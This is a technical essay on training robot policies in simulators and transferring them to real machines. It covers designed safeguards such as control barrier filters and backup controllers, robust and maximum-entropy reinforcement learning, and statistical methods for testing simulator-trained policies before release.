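Matching the simulator's noise to the real world doesn't always give the best results. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of agents in 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In each pair, one agent trained in the version used for the test, while the other trained in a different version, usually one without the added noise. The researchers created this noise by adding random numbers to the probabilities of moving from one game state to another, so that normally impossible moves sometimes happened.

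In many variants, the agent trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than the agent trained with noise. The same pattern appeared in some games with more meaningful changes. In Pac-Man, for example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones.

This is possible only because training was limited, in this case to 1,000 episodes. With unlimited training and a perfect learning method, an agent trained on the noisy game would find the best policy for it, and no other agent could do better. Noise makes it harder to learn which actions are better. If two actions differ by 1 point on average, an agent needs about 25 times as many attempts to tell them apart when the standard deviation of the scores is 5 rather than 1.

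Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. When both agents had tried similar actions in the same states, the one trained in the quieter game tended to do as well or better. When their experience differed more, the agent trained in the test game usually won. The evidence is modest. The correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in score was 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. Both correlations are positive, which contradicts the researchers' explanation if their definitions are taken literally.

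The games were small, and most of the agents stored a separate value for each state and action instead of using a neural network. The tests also provide little evidence about wrong parameters, such as the braking robot's friction, which reducing noise would not correct. Earlier work on real robots also suggests the opposite. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found that controllers transferred best when the simulator's noise roughly matched the robot's, and less well with no noise or twice as much.

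One way to reconcile these results is to start with little variation and add more as the policy improves, as automatic domain randomisation does. The agent can then learn the basic skill before it has to cope with every disturbance. Bono and colleagues didn't test such a schedule, so it is unclear whether the advantage they found would persist under one.

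## Designing robustness in, and how far it can replace learning

Varied training protects a robot only in conditions that resemble the ones it trained in. Engineers can also build protection into the robot's body, its control software or a check on its commands. This protection doesn't depend on the training data, but it can fail if the engineers' assumptions are wrong.

### From the body to the software

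Some protection needs no computation. Suppose a robot is fitting a peg into a hole, and its camera misjudges the hole's position by 1 mm. If the arm and wrist have a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, the peg presses against the edge of the hole with 100 N and may jam or break. With a compliant wrist of 1,000 N/m, the force is only 1 N, and a sloped rim can guide the peg into place. The wrist tolerates this error whatever policy moves the arm. The compliant wrist is less precise, though, since a 1 kg peg makes it sag by about 1 cm.

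A robot's shape can also rule out some failures. A wheeled robot braking on a level floor can tip forward only if the coefficient of friction exceeds b/c, where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels and c is the height of its centre of mass. If b is 30 cm and c is 20 cm, the coefficient would have to exceed 1.5. Ordinary floors have less friction than that, so no policy can tip this robot by braking on them, though a policy can still drive it over a ledge.

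Many robots also have a fast, designed controller beneath the learned policy. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy for a humanoid chooses target joint positions 50 times a second, and a conventional controller tracks them 1,000 times a second. This proportional-derivative, or PD, controller applies a torque of

kₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

If kₚ is 100 N m per radian, a joint with 2 N m of friction that the simulator leaves out stops at most 0.02 radians, or about one degree, from its target. The policy doesn't have to learn about the friction. If the policy commanded torques directly, the same friction would affect every movement until the policy corrected for it.

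Another option is to leave dangerous commands out of the action space, the set of commands available to a policy. For example, if the network can only set a speed between 0 and 3 m/s, it cannot command 4 m/s, however badly it was trained. Aljalbout and colleagues list such action abstractions among the methods that have helped policies transfer to real robots. One example is the navigation policy for Spot, which chose walking speeds and left balance to the manufacturer's controller. But a fixed limit is the same at every distance from a ledge, and a speed that is safe 2 m away may send the robot over the edge from 50 cm.

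Smoothness limits cap how much a command can change between steps. If a joint's target can move by at most 0.05 radians every 20 ms, a jittery policy can't jerk the joint back and forth. However, a robot that must swing its leg one radian to avoid a fall will need 0.4 seconds. The simulator must include the limit too, or the policy will learn movements that the real robot blocks, as happened with the robot arm that reached only 6% of its targets.

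Engineers can also divide a system into modules, such as one that locates the ledge, one that plans a speed and one that controls the wheels. They can check the first module's distance estimate with a tape measure, but a single network that turns images into motor commands doesn't output a distance to check. They can replace the wheels and their controller without retraining the vision system. But the modules depend on one another. If three modules each work in 99% of runs and fail independently, a robot that needs all three succeeds in only about 97% of runs.

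### The barrier condition

A safety filter can allow more than a fixed limit because it takes the robot's current state into account. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a widely used kind. The engineer defines a function h of the state that is zero or positive in a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. The filter then allows only actions for which

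dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. (The theory also allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition prevents it from falling any further. Inside the set, h may fall, but no faster than an exponential decay that never reaches zero. If a disturbance pushes the robot out of the set, h is negative and the condition makes it rise again. Some earlier methods allowed no decrease in h anywhere, which would prevent a robot from approaching a ledge even when it had plenty of room.

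For the braking robot, the distance to the ledge, d, is a poor choice for h. A robot 10 cm from the ledge at 5 m/s has a positive d but can't stop in time. Ames and colleagues show how to avoid this problem with a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking. For each state, h is the smallest safety margin that would occur if the robot began the manoeuvre now. If the engineer assumes a friction of at least μ₀, this gives

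h = d − v²/(2μ₀g)

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

Now let the robot choose its acceleration u continuously, with negative values for braking. The distance d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/(μ₀g)

Putting this into the barrier condition gives an upper limit on acceleration:

u ≤ μ₀g(αh/v − 1)

When h reaches zero, the limit is −μ₀g, the acceleration of the backup manoeuvre. Further from the ledge, the limit depends on α. With μ₀ = 0.3, a distance of 2 m and a speed of 3 m/s, an emergency stop would take 1.53 m, so h is 0.47 m. If α is 10 per second, the robot may still accelerate at up to 1.68 m/s². If α is 1 per second, it must already brake at 2.48 m/s² or more. A larger α therefore lets the robot get closer to the ledge before it has to brake hard.

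### Changing an action as little as possible

If the policy's action meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it looks for the nearest action that does. Writing k for the policy's action and u for the action sent to the motors, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In the example with α = 10, the filter reduces the policy's commanded acceleration from 2 m/s² to 1.68 m/s², but leaves a command of 0.5 m/s² unchanged.

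A robot usually has several motors, so u is a list of numbers. In the models that Ames and colleagues use, dh/dt depends linearly on u, so the condition divides the possible commands into an allowed side and a forbidden side. If k is on the forbidden side, the solution is the point on the boundary nearest to k. This is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second. With one condition and no motor limits, a simple formula gives the answer.

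Motor limits could leave the filter with no permitted action. Basing h on a backup manoeuvre that the robot can actually perform prevents this under mild conditions, because the backup action always satisfies the barrier condition within the safe set.

The same method works for keeping a safe distance between cars. Here h is the distance to the car ahead minus the product of the follower's speed and a minimum time gap. With a gap of two seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s has to stay at least 40 m behind. Ames and colleagues describe experiments with small wheeled robots that kept such a distance and stayed in their lane.

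### Switching to a backup controller

A simpler filter doesn't adjust the policy's action but either accepts it or hands control to the backup controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a version that works as follows at each step:

1. Simulate the policy's proposed action, followed by the backup controller for a fixed time.
2. If the simulated robot stays safe, carry out the proposed action.
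3. If it doesn't, let the backup controller act instead.

Suppose the braking robot is 1.2 m from the ledge, moving at 2.6 m/s, and the policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.02 seconds. The robot would then be 1.15 m from the ledge but need 1.18 m to stop on a floor with a friction of 0.3. The filter therefore rejects the action and brakes, and the robot stops about 5 cm from the ledge. The filter accepts an action only if the backup could still stop the robot afterwards, so the robot stays safe if it starts in a safe state, the simulation is accurate, and the simulation covers enough time for the robot to stop.

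A backup controller is verified only if engineers have shown that it works in every state where the filter may need it. This is easy for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, which can just stop. But a drone can't switch off its motors in the air, and a running humanoid that freezes will fall. For machines like these, researchers often train the backup controller as well. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, both the backup and the estimate of which states are safe are neural networks trained in a simulator. Such a filter may work well, but it again depends on training data, so it loses the main advantage of built-in robustness.

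### A speed limit for the braking robot

In its original form, the braking robot makes only one choice, its speed 2 m before the ledge. With an assumed friction of at least 0.3, the filter's limit is

v = √(2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 2) = 3.43 m/s

(By coincidence, this was also the best average speed on floors with friction between 0.1 and 0.9.) The policy trained on a friction of 0.8 still chooses 5.60 m/s, but the filter reduces this to 3.43. On the real floor, where friction is 0.5, the robot stops after 1.2 m and scores 3.43 instead of zero. Any policy that chose a speed above 3.43 m/s would get the same result, regardless of its training.

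If the friction is 0.2, the robot needs 3 m to stop and goes over the ledge. The proof can be correct and still not prevent this, because it covers only floors with a friction of at least 0.3. It may also rest on an unstated assumption that the brakes respond instantly. If they take 0.1 seconds to respond, the filtered robot travels 34 cm too far even on a floor with a friction of exactly 0.3. To allow for both the delay and a friction of 0.2, the engineer would have to lower the speed limit to 2.61 m/s.

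### The case for design

A designed limit works in states that are missing from the training data. The ANYmal D recordings, for example, contain no falls, but an engineer who can describe mathematically how a robot loses its balance can still design a filter against falls.

Designing robustness in matters most for rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that a set of 10,000 recorded runs doesn't include it. Training on those runs can't prepare a policy for the hazard, unless the policy happens to learn a suitable response from something else. If engineers know about the hazard, they can design a response without waiting for an accident to provide data.

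Methods that train policies to be robust also have serious weaknesses. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 simulated tasks in which a disturbance can change what an agent observes, what it does or how its environment behaves. In the paper's tests, several leading algorithms, including some designed for robustness, often performed poorly on difficult tasks even when only one of these three was disturbed.

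Successful demonstrations can hide such weaknesses. Safety researcher David Woods describes this problem, known as Doyle's catch after the control engineer John Doyle. Modern simulators and prototyping tools let engineers demonstrate almost anything under ideal enough conditions, but a system needs far more robustness to work in the real world. For example, the braking robot can stop from 5.60 m/s a hundred times in a row in a dry workshop and still fail on its first run on the real floor. Designed systems have the same problem, since a filter that assumes a friction of 0.8 would pass the same demonstration.

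### The case for learning

Designers also work from models, which can contain the same errors as a simulator. An engineer who gives the simulator a friction of 0.8 could easily use the same number in the filter, which would then allow 5.60 m/s.

Doyle himself found a famous example of a fragile design. In the 1970s, engineers often used a controller called LQG, which is mathematically optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise. It combines feedback with a Kalman filter, which estimates the system's state from noisy measurements. If the controller has one motor and can measure the full state directly, it doesn't need the filter, and the system stays stable even if the motor delivers only a little more than half the intended force. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that when the controller has to use a Kalman filter, no margin for such errors is guaranteed,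 however small.

He proved this with a system described by just two variables. If m is the motor's real strength divided by its assumed strength, the system becomes unstable when

m > 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here σ is the strength of the disturbances the designer expects, and q is the penalty for deviating from the target, relative to the penalty for using the motor. If σ and q are both 60, d and f are both 10, so a motor more than 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Larger values of σ and q reduce the margin further, although engineers had often raised them in the hope of making their controllers less sensitive to errors. Doyle concluded that designers had to test the margins of each controller individually.

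His result shows the danger of optimising for one exact model, but it is weaker evidence that learning is better than design. A policy trained in a single simulator has the same problem; the braking robot, for example, left itself no margin. Control engineers later developed robust control, in which they state a range of possible errors and design for all of them.

Even then, they have to consider how errors combine. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht warns that someone who considers only independent errors in a system with many inputs and outputs may believe it is stable when it is far from stable. Similarly, the braking robot moving at 4 m/s can stop within 2 m if friction is 0.45 instead of 0.5, or if the brakes respond 0.05 seconds late. If both happen, it needs 2.01 m and goes over the ledge.

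Recht says people dislike robust control because it produces conservative policies. The braking robot's filter reduces the best possible score on the real floor from 4.43 to 3.43, a loss of 23%. On a floor with friction of 0.9, the loss is 42%.

A filter can also stop a robot from finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that would reliably reach its target may no longer do so when a filter changes its actions. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a goal directly behind a round pillar. As it approaches the pillar, the filter removes the forward part of its command. Nothing remains to steer it sideways, so the robot stops. A slight push may be enough to send it round this pillar, but the paper notes that some unwanted stopping points are stable, so a robot returns to them after small disturbances.

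Learned controllers have also performed impressively in four-legged walking on difficult terrain and in drone racing. The drone-racing system Swift beat human pilots, which doesn't prove that its policy is better than a designed controller. It also did better than a conventional controller in simulation, though the comparison favoured Swift. Swift still relied on a designed low-level controller to drive its motors.

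### Robustness from unpredictable actions

Some training methods can produce robust policies without varying the simulator. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the policy a bonus for choosing among several actions instead of always taking the same one:

maximise E[ Σ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λH(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

The entropy H measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, tested this on a simulated arm that pushes a puck to a goal. An ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit an obstacle added after training. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and some still led to the goal.

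Eysenbach and Levine first prove that maximum-entropy training protects against certain errors in the reward. For example, suppose one action earns 2 and another earns 1. An adversary may change both rewards as long as the average of e^(reduction) over the two actions doesn't exceed 1, where an increase counts as a negative reduction. If a policy always takes the first action, the adversary can reduce its reward to about 1.31. With λ = 1, a maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73% of the time, and the adversary can't reduce its average reward below 1.62.

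Protection against errors in the dynamics requires a different reward during training:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a)

where T is the number of steps in an episode and r must be positive. The logarithm penalises low rewards heavily, and the second term favours actions with unpredictable results. Eysenbach and Levine prove that

worst-case return ≥ T × exp(maximum-entropy score on r̄)

where the worst case covers stated sets of dynamics and rewards near those used in training. A policy with more entropy has a larger set, so the theorem offers little protection if λ is small.

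The braking robot doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because a fall scores zero, but it still illustrates the protection. With λ = 1 and equally predictable results at every speed, training in the simulator teaches the robot to pick a random speed up to 5.60 m/s, with probability proportional to the speed. On the real floor, it stops in 62.5% of runs and scores 1.85 on average. That is better than an ordinary policy from the same simulator, which scores zero there, but worse than the filtered robot, which scores 3.43 every time.

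The theorem gives a lower bound, which may be far below the actual return. The sets of environments it covers differ from those used in most work on robust control, and Eysenbach and Levine don't know whether the result extends to the usual ones. Calculating r̄ may require a good model of the dynamics, which engineers often lack. In a simulated peg-insertion test, both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that the entropy bonus can make training fail on tasks that require precise actions.

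### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model describes how each part of the environment affects the others.

Suppose an agent has to predict whether a floor is wet. Wet floors shine, so shine is a good clue in its training data. If someone polishes every floor, an agent that treats shine as evidence of water will make many mistakes. The agent needs to know that water causes shine, and not the reverse, to predict well both before and after such a change.

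The proof shows how to recover this knowledge from the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent scores 1 for each correct prediction, and let P be the probability that a polished floor is wet. A researcher tells the agent that someone has polished the floor and that there is a probability q that they also dried it. The floor is then wet with probability (1 − q)P, so the best prediction changes from "wet" to "dry" when (1 − q)P falls below one half. If the agent changes its prediction at q = 0.2, P must be 0.625. The researcher can repeat the test with an unpolished floor. If the probability of wetness is the same, polishing has no effect on it. With enough such questions, researchers can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's score. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong too.

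The theorem assumes that the agent does well under a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects only its score, not the environment. This excludes most robots, since a robot that brakes changes its own position. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that agents that can pursue many different goals also need a model of their environment, unless they look only one step ahead.

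Richens and Everitt also don't show that training will produce a causal model. As with the brake light, the data may not be enough to tell which of two things causes the other. Someone then has to add data from deliberate changes, such as polishing some floors, or supply part of the model by hand. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* takes the second approach. It represents each possible shift as a change to a causal model, and the agent updates the probability of each shift as it gathers evidence.

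### Tests with and without filters

Recent tests suggest that filters and safety training work better together than separately. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) compares them on a simulated humanoid called Digit, which had to keep its foot placement within a limit. One policy trained only on the walking task, while another also received a reward for respecting the limit. The researchers tested both with and without a filter and scored how much they violated the limit:

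| Training | Violation score without filter | Violation score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Walking task only | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Walking task and safety reward | 0.13 | 0 |

Training with the safety reward reduced violations more than adding a filter to the ordinary policy, which still sometimes exceeded the limit with the filter on. Only the combination of safety-reward training and the filter had no measured violations. Walking performance appears to have suffered only modestly. With the filter on, the ordinary policy still broadly followed the commanded speed. The safety-trained policy did too, but with visible temporary deviations.

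One reason to combine them is that a policy trained without a filter may keep choosing actions that the filter has to change. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn a competitive game with the same filter they will use in deployment. Training includes the effects of each correction, so the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. The filter uses a learned safety estimate to search for the nearest acceptable action, and switches to a learned backup policy if it finds none.

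*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and de Sa, 2025) instead uses the filter only during training. It reports that the policy learns to respect the limits and can then run safely without a filter, including on a real humanoid robot. This avoids the excessive caution that can result from adding a filter only at deployment. But without the filter, no designed check enforces the limits in states that training didn't cover.

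In theory, a filter doesn't have to reduce performance. Suppose it blocks an action only if no sequence of later actions could keep the robot safe. The best safe policy would never choose a blocked action, so it would score the same with or without the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* develops this argument. Real filters have to approximate this ideal, and if the engineer doesn't know the exact friction, the filter must also block some actions that would have been safe.

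A safety filter also has to run fast enough. The filter in *Shield-Loco* (2026) looks five footsteps ahead for a four-legged robot, but it needs so much computation that it updates only three times a second, while the walking policy runs at 50 steps a second. Between updates, a ball rolling at 1.1 m/s travels 37 cm. *Layered Safety* (2026) combines a slow predictive filter with a fast one that reacts to the current situation. In tests on a real four-legged robot, the predictive filter alone failed with moving obstacles because it updated too slowly. The fast filter alone was robust but interfered with the robot's intended movement more than necessary. The combination had the highest success rate in every experiment, including one in which researchers rolled a yoga ball towards a humanoid.

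Evidence from real robots is still limited. *FAITH* uses a learned filter that chooses the action with the least predicted harm when it can find no safe one. The paper demonstrates the filter on a real humanoid but collects no safety statistics there and doesn't measure the effects of sensor noise or delays. It also says that the filter has no formal guarantee, partly because of errors in what the filter has learned.

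### Matching the means to the hazard

Design works best when engineers can describe a danger, the robot can detect it and a safe response is available. Learning is more useful when the right behaviour depends on details that nobody can list in advance, such as how each stone moves under a robot's foot. Many robots face both kinds of hazard.

| Hazard | Suitable means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
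| A known limit with serious consequences, such as a ledge | Safety filter with a verified backup | The sensor misses the ledge, or the floor is more slippery than assumed |
| Small errors in joint friction or object position | Fast feedback and compliant parts | The error is too large for the motor or the part to absorb |
| Commands that are harmful in any situation | Restricted action space and smoothness limits | The limits also block a necessary emergency movement |
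| Varied terrain, contacts or lighting | Varied training, with adaptation where the robot can recover from mistakes | The real conditions don't resemble any in training |
| A rare event that engineers can foresee | Designed response, with added examples in the simulator | Nobody checks whether the response works on the real robot |
| A faulty camera or other sensor | A separate sensor for the filter | Both sensors fail for the same reason, such as fog |
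| A danger that nobody has foreseen | Low speed and force, with supervised trials before wider use | The danger doesn't appear during the trials |

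## Testing a simulator-trained agent before release

Supervised trials on the real machine can reveal dangers nobody foresaw, but they are slow and expensive, so developers also test policies in simulators. They then have to find out whether simulated scores predict real ones, and how many real trials they still need.

### Ranking policies and predicting their scores

One way to check a simulator is to run several policies both in simulation and in reality, and to calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. If policy i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies, then

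correlation = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising line, and near zero if they have no linear relationship. Suppose a developer tests four policies in two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 85% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 75% | 35% |
| D | 30% | 65% | 50% |
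| Correlation with real success | | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Average performance gap | | 35 points | 0 points |

Simulator 1 ranks the policies perfectly, but a developer who required a simulated success rate of 90% would release policy A, which fails in 40% of real runs. A constant gap between simulated and real scores doesn't affect the correlation, because the correlation formula subtracts each set's average before comparing the scores. Simulator 2 is right on average, but it ranks D above A, so it is useless for choosing a policy.

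Many robotics papers also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, this measure considers every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real-world performance. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. It is zero for Simulator 1 and 0.20, or 20 percentage points, for Simulator 2. *SimFoundry* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes from video, uses both measures.

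A correlation can also be high because the chosen policies are easy to rank. If the developer adds a broken policy that scores zero everywhere, Simulator 2's correlation rises from −0.14 to 0.79, although it ranks the four working policies no better than before.

### The Habitat study

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether results from Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, would hold on a real robot. A navigation contest that year had taken place entirely in Habitat. In the contest's task, a robot receives the distance and direction of a goal in an unfamiliar place and must stop within 20 cm of it.

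The researchers scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat. They trained nine policies, which differed in their visual input and in the settings of the training simulator. Each policy drove five routes in each arrangement, three times in the room and three times in its simulated copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

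With the contest's settings, nearly all the policies succeeded in almost every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. It was 0.603 for a second score, which also rewards short paths.

Much of the problem came from collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Habitat then measured the step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through the wall. The policies learned to take shortcuts by driving into obstacles, and some of their paths came out shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact, so it could not take these shortcuts.

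Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the test simulator, without retraining the policies. They also tried 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements, with and without sliding. The best match had no sliding and no noise:

| | Contest settings | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, by path score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
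| Average simulated path score (real average 0.57) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high. The researchers picked the best of 22 settings using the same real runs they used to calculate the correlations, and the best of many scores tends to be partly luck. Testing new policies in a different room would have been fairer.

Later navigation research also turned sliding off, as in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020). *EmbodiedSplat* (2025), which reconstructs scenes from phone recordings, reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulated and real-world performance.

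### World models as test beds

Researchers now test robot arms in similar ways. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results for four kinds of policy on three tasks in reconstructed scenes, with simulated success rates close to the real ones. Other researchers test policies in world models that generate video of what the robot's cameras would see.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes such a test at Google DeepMind. Researchers used the simulator to evaluate eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately under familiar conditions, but it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. It was therefore better suited to choosing a version than to estimating how often that version would fail.

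Predictions that are too low lead to unnecessary caution, but world models can also turn a failed grasp into a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted videos with results from a physics simulator. For its baseline predictions, the fitted line is

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

so a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 18% of the time, while one at 90% appears to reach 91%. The error flatters the worst policies most. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *ProWorld* (2026) tackles the same problem by adding failed attempts to the world model's training data.

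*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 real sessions. However, its world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the policy could not react to what the model generated. *RoboWorld* (2026) lets the policy react. It closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies using 100 hours of processor time, and the match improved with more trials. In both studies, a language model judged whether the robot had succeeded, and its mistakes could also distort the scores.

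These correlations may not hold for other policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits the simulator's errors. The Gemini policies had learned from recordings of human-operated robots, so they had no opportunity to learn the Veo model's weaknesses, as a policy trained inside that model would have.

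### Building the robots that passed

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested robot designs that had passed in simulation by building them. At MIT, they had four language-model agents design small machines from standard parts, motors and 3D-printed pieces. The machines had to cross ten kinds of obstacle, such as a wall, a narrow bridge and a rope, at three levels of difficulty. Each robot followed a fixed program of motor commands, so it could not correct errors as a policy with sensors might.

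The first simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed its real obstacle in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of place. One of the agents then improved the simulator by requesting measurements and comparing simulated runs with videos of real ones. For example, one kind of pin resisted turning with 4.5 N mm, not the 24.5 N mm used in the simulator.

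Of the 86 designs that passed in the improved simulator, 57 (66%) also crossed the real obstacle. The rate was 77% at the easiest level, 68% at the middle and 42% at the hardest. A developer who had checked the simulator only on easy obstacles would have trusted it too much on hard ones.

These rates are generous, because a design needed only one success in up to three attempts. The researchers also built mostly designs that had passed in simulation, so the test shows how often a simulated pass was wrong but not how often a simulated failure was. In a separate test, each of four robots faced all ten obstacles. Two of them crossed six real obstacles after passing only five in simulation, which suggests that simulated failures can be wrong too.

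The agents then watched videos of their failures on the two easier levels and redesigned the robots. They could also correct the simulator, as long as the corrected version reproduced the failure. After one round, 62 of 67 designs (93%) crossed, up from 49 (73%). This measures repair rather than performance on new obstacles, because each agent had seen its robot fail on the same course. The researchers also didn't separate the effect of correcting the simulator from the effect of watching the video.

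### How many real runs are enough?

Real trials don't share the simulator's errors, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. In a blog post about its RoboLab benchmark, NVIDIA gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. If the true rate were 80.5%, a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95.9%, a result this bad or worse would be equally unlikely. With 1,030 runs at the same observed success rate, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

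Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If a policy fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent that fails on 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test runs without failure. Completing all 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day could still have about ten failures a day. For n flawless runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level is roughly 3/n, so showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without failure.

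The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions match those of deployment.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Developers can combine cheap simulated runs with a small number of real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running the policy in some scenes both in simulation and in reality. Their estimate of the real score is

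average simulated score in all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The developer picks 50 of these scenes at random and recreates them with the real robot. In those 50, the policy succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 66% in reality. The simulated success rate is about 14 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 scenes is 71%. This estimate is higher than 66% because the 50 scenes were slightly harder than average in simulation.

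The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the developer picks the paired scenes at random. Its precision depends on whether the simulator predicts which scenes the policy will fail in. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ², and their correlation across scenes is c, the variance of the difference between them is

2σ²(1 − c)

With plenty of simulated runs, this variance replaces the variance σ² of real scores alone, so pairing helps only if the correlation c exceeds 0.5. Here c is calculated across scenes for one policy, whereas Kadian and colleagues compared policies. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still predict poorly which scenes a given policy will fail in.

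Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, it cut the number of real trials the developer needed by over 25%. With another policy and a correlation of 0.59, it cut the number by over 20%. When they tested that second policy only from easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

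### A release procedure

Before testing, the developer should write down what counts as a failure, what failure rate is acceptable and what would stop the trials. A simple success rate can miss bad behaviour. NVIDIA describes a robot that succeeded by the ordinary measure because it put all the plastic bottles in a bin, as instructed, even though it also threw in an orange.

Early tests can run in simulation, under conditions that differ from those in training. Google DeepMind's researchers edited images of real scenes to change the background, add toys or replace the object that the robot had to handle. For their best policy, the world model correctly predicted that a new object would be the hardest change for the robot to handle. The videos also showed a reason for the difficulty, with the robot reaching for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. The researchers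 also added hazards to the scenes to look for unsafe behaviour, and reproduced some of it on the real robot.

Worst-case tests search for the most damaging combination of conditions. Ten parameters with a high and a low setting each give 1,024 combinations, and testing them all is practical only in simulation. Running the policy in a second simulator can also expose tricks that work only in the first. But these tests miss anything that all the simulators leave out. Nehme and colleagues required each redesigned robot to pass at least three of five simulations with varied motor strength and timing. All 18 redesigns passed, but four failed on the real course.

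Real trials can then begin at low speed, at one site and under supervision, and expand in stages. The early stages limit harm, but they can miss problems that appear later. At 2 m/s, the braking robot stops well before the ledge every time, but that isn't direct evidence that it will at 5 m/s. An engineer who measures the stopping distance would find the error on the first run, because the robot needs 41 cm instead of the simulated 25 cm. Recording such measurements at each stage is more informative than counting failures. A two-week trial in summer still won't show how the robot performs in winter light or with a worn tyre.

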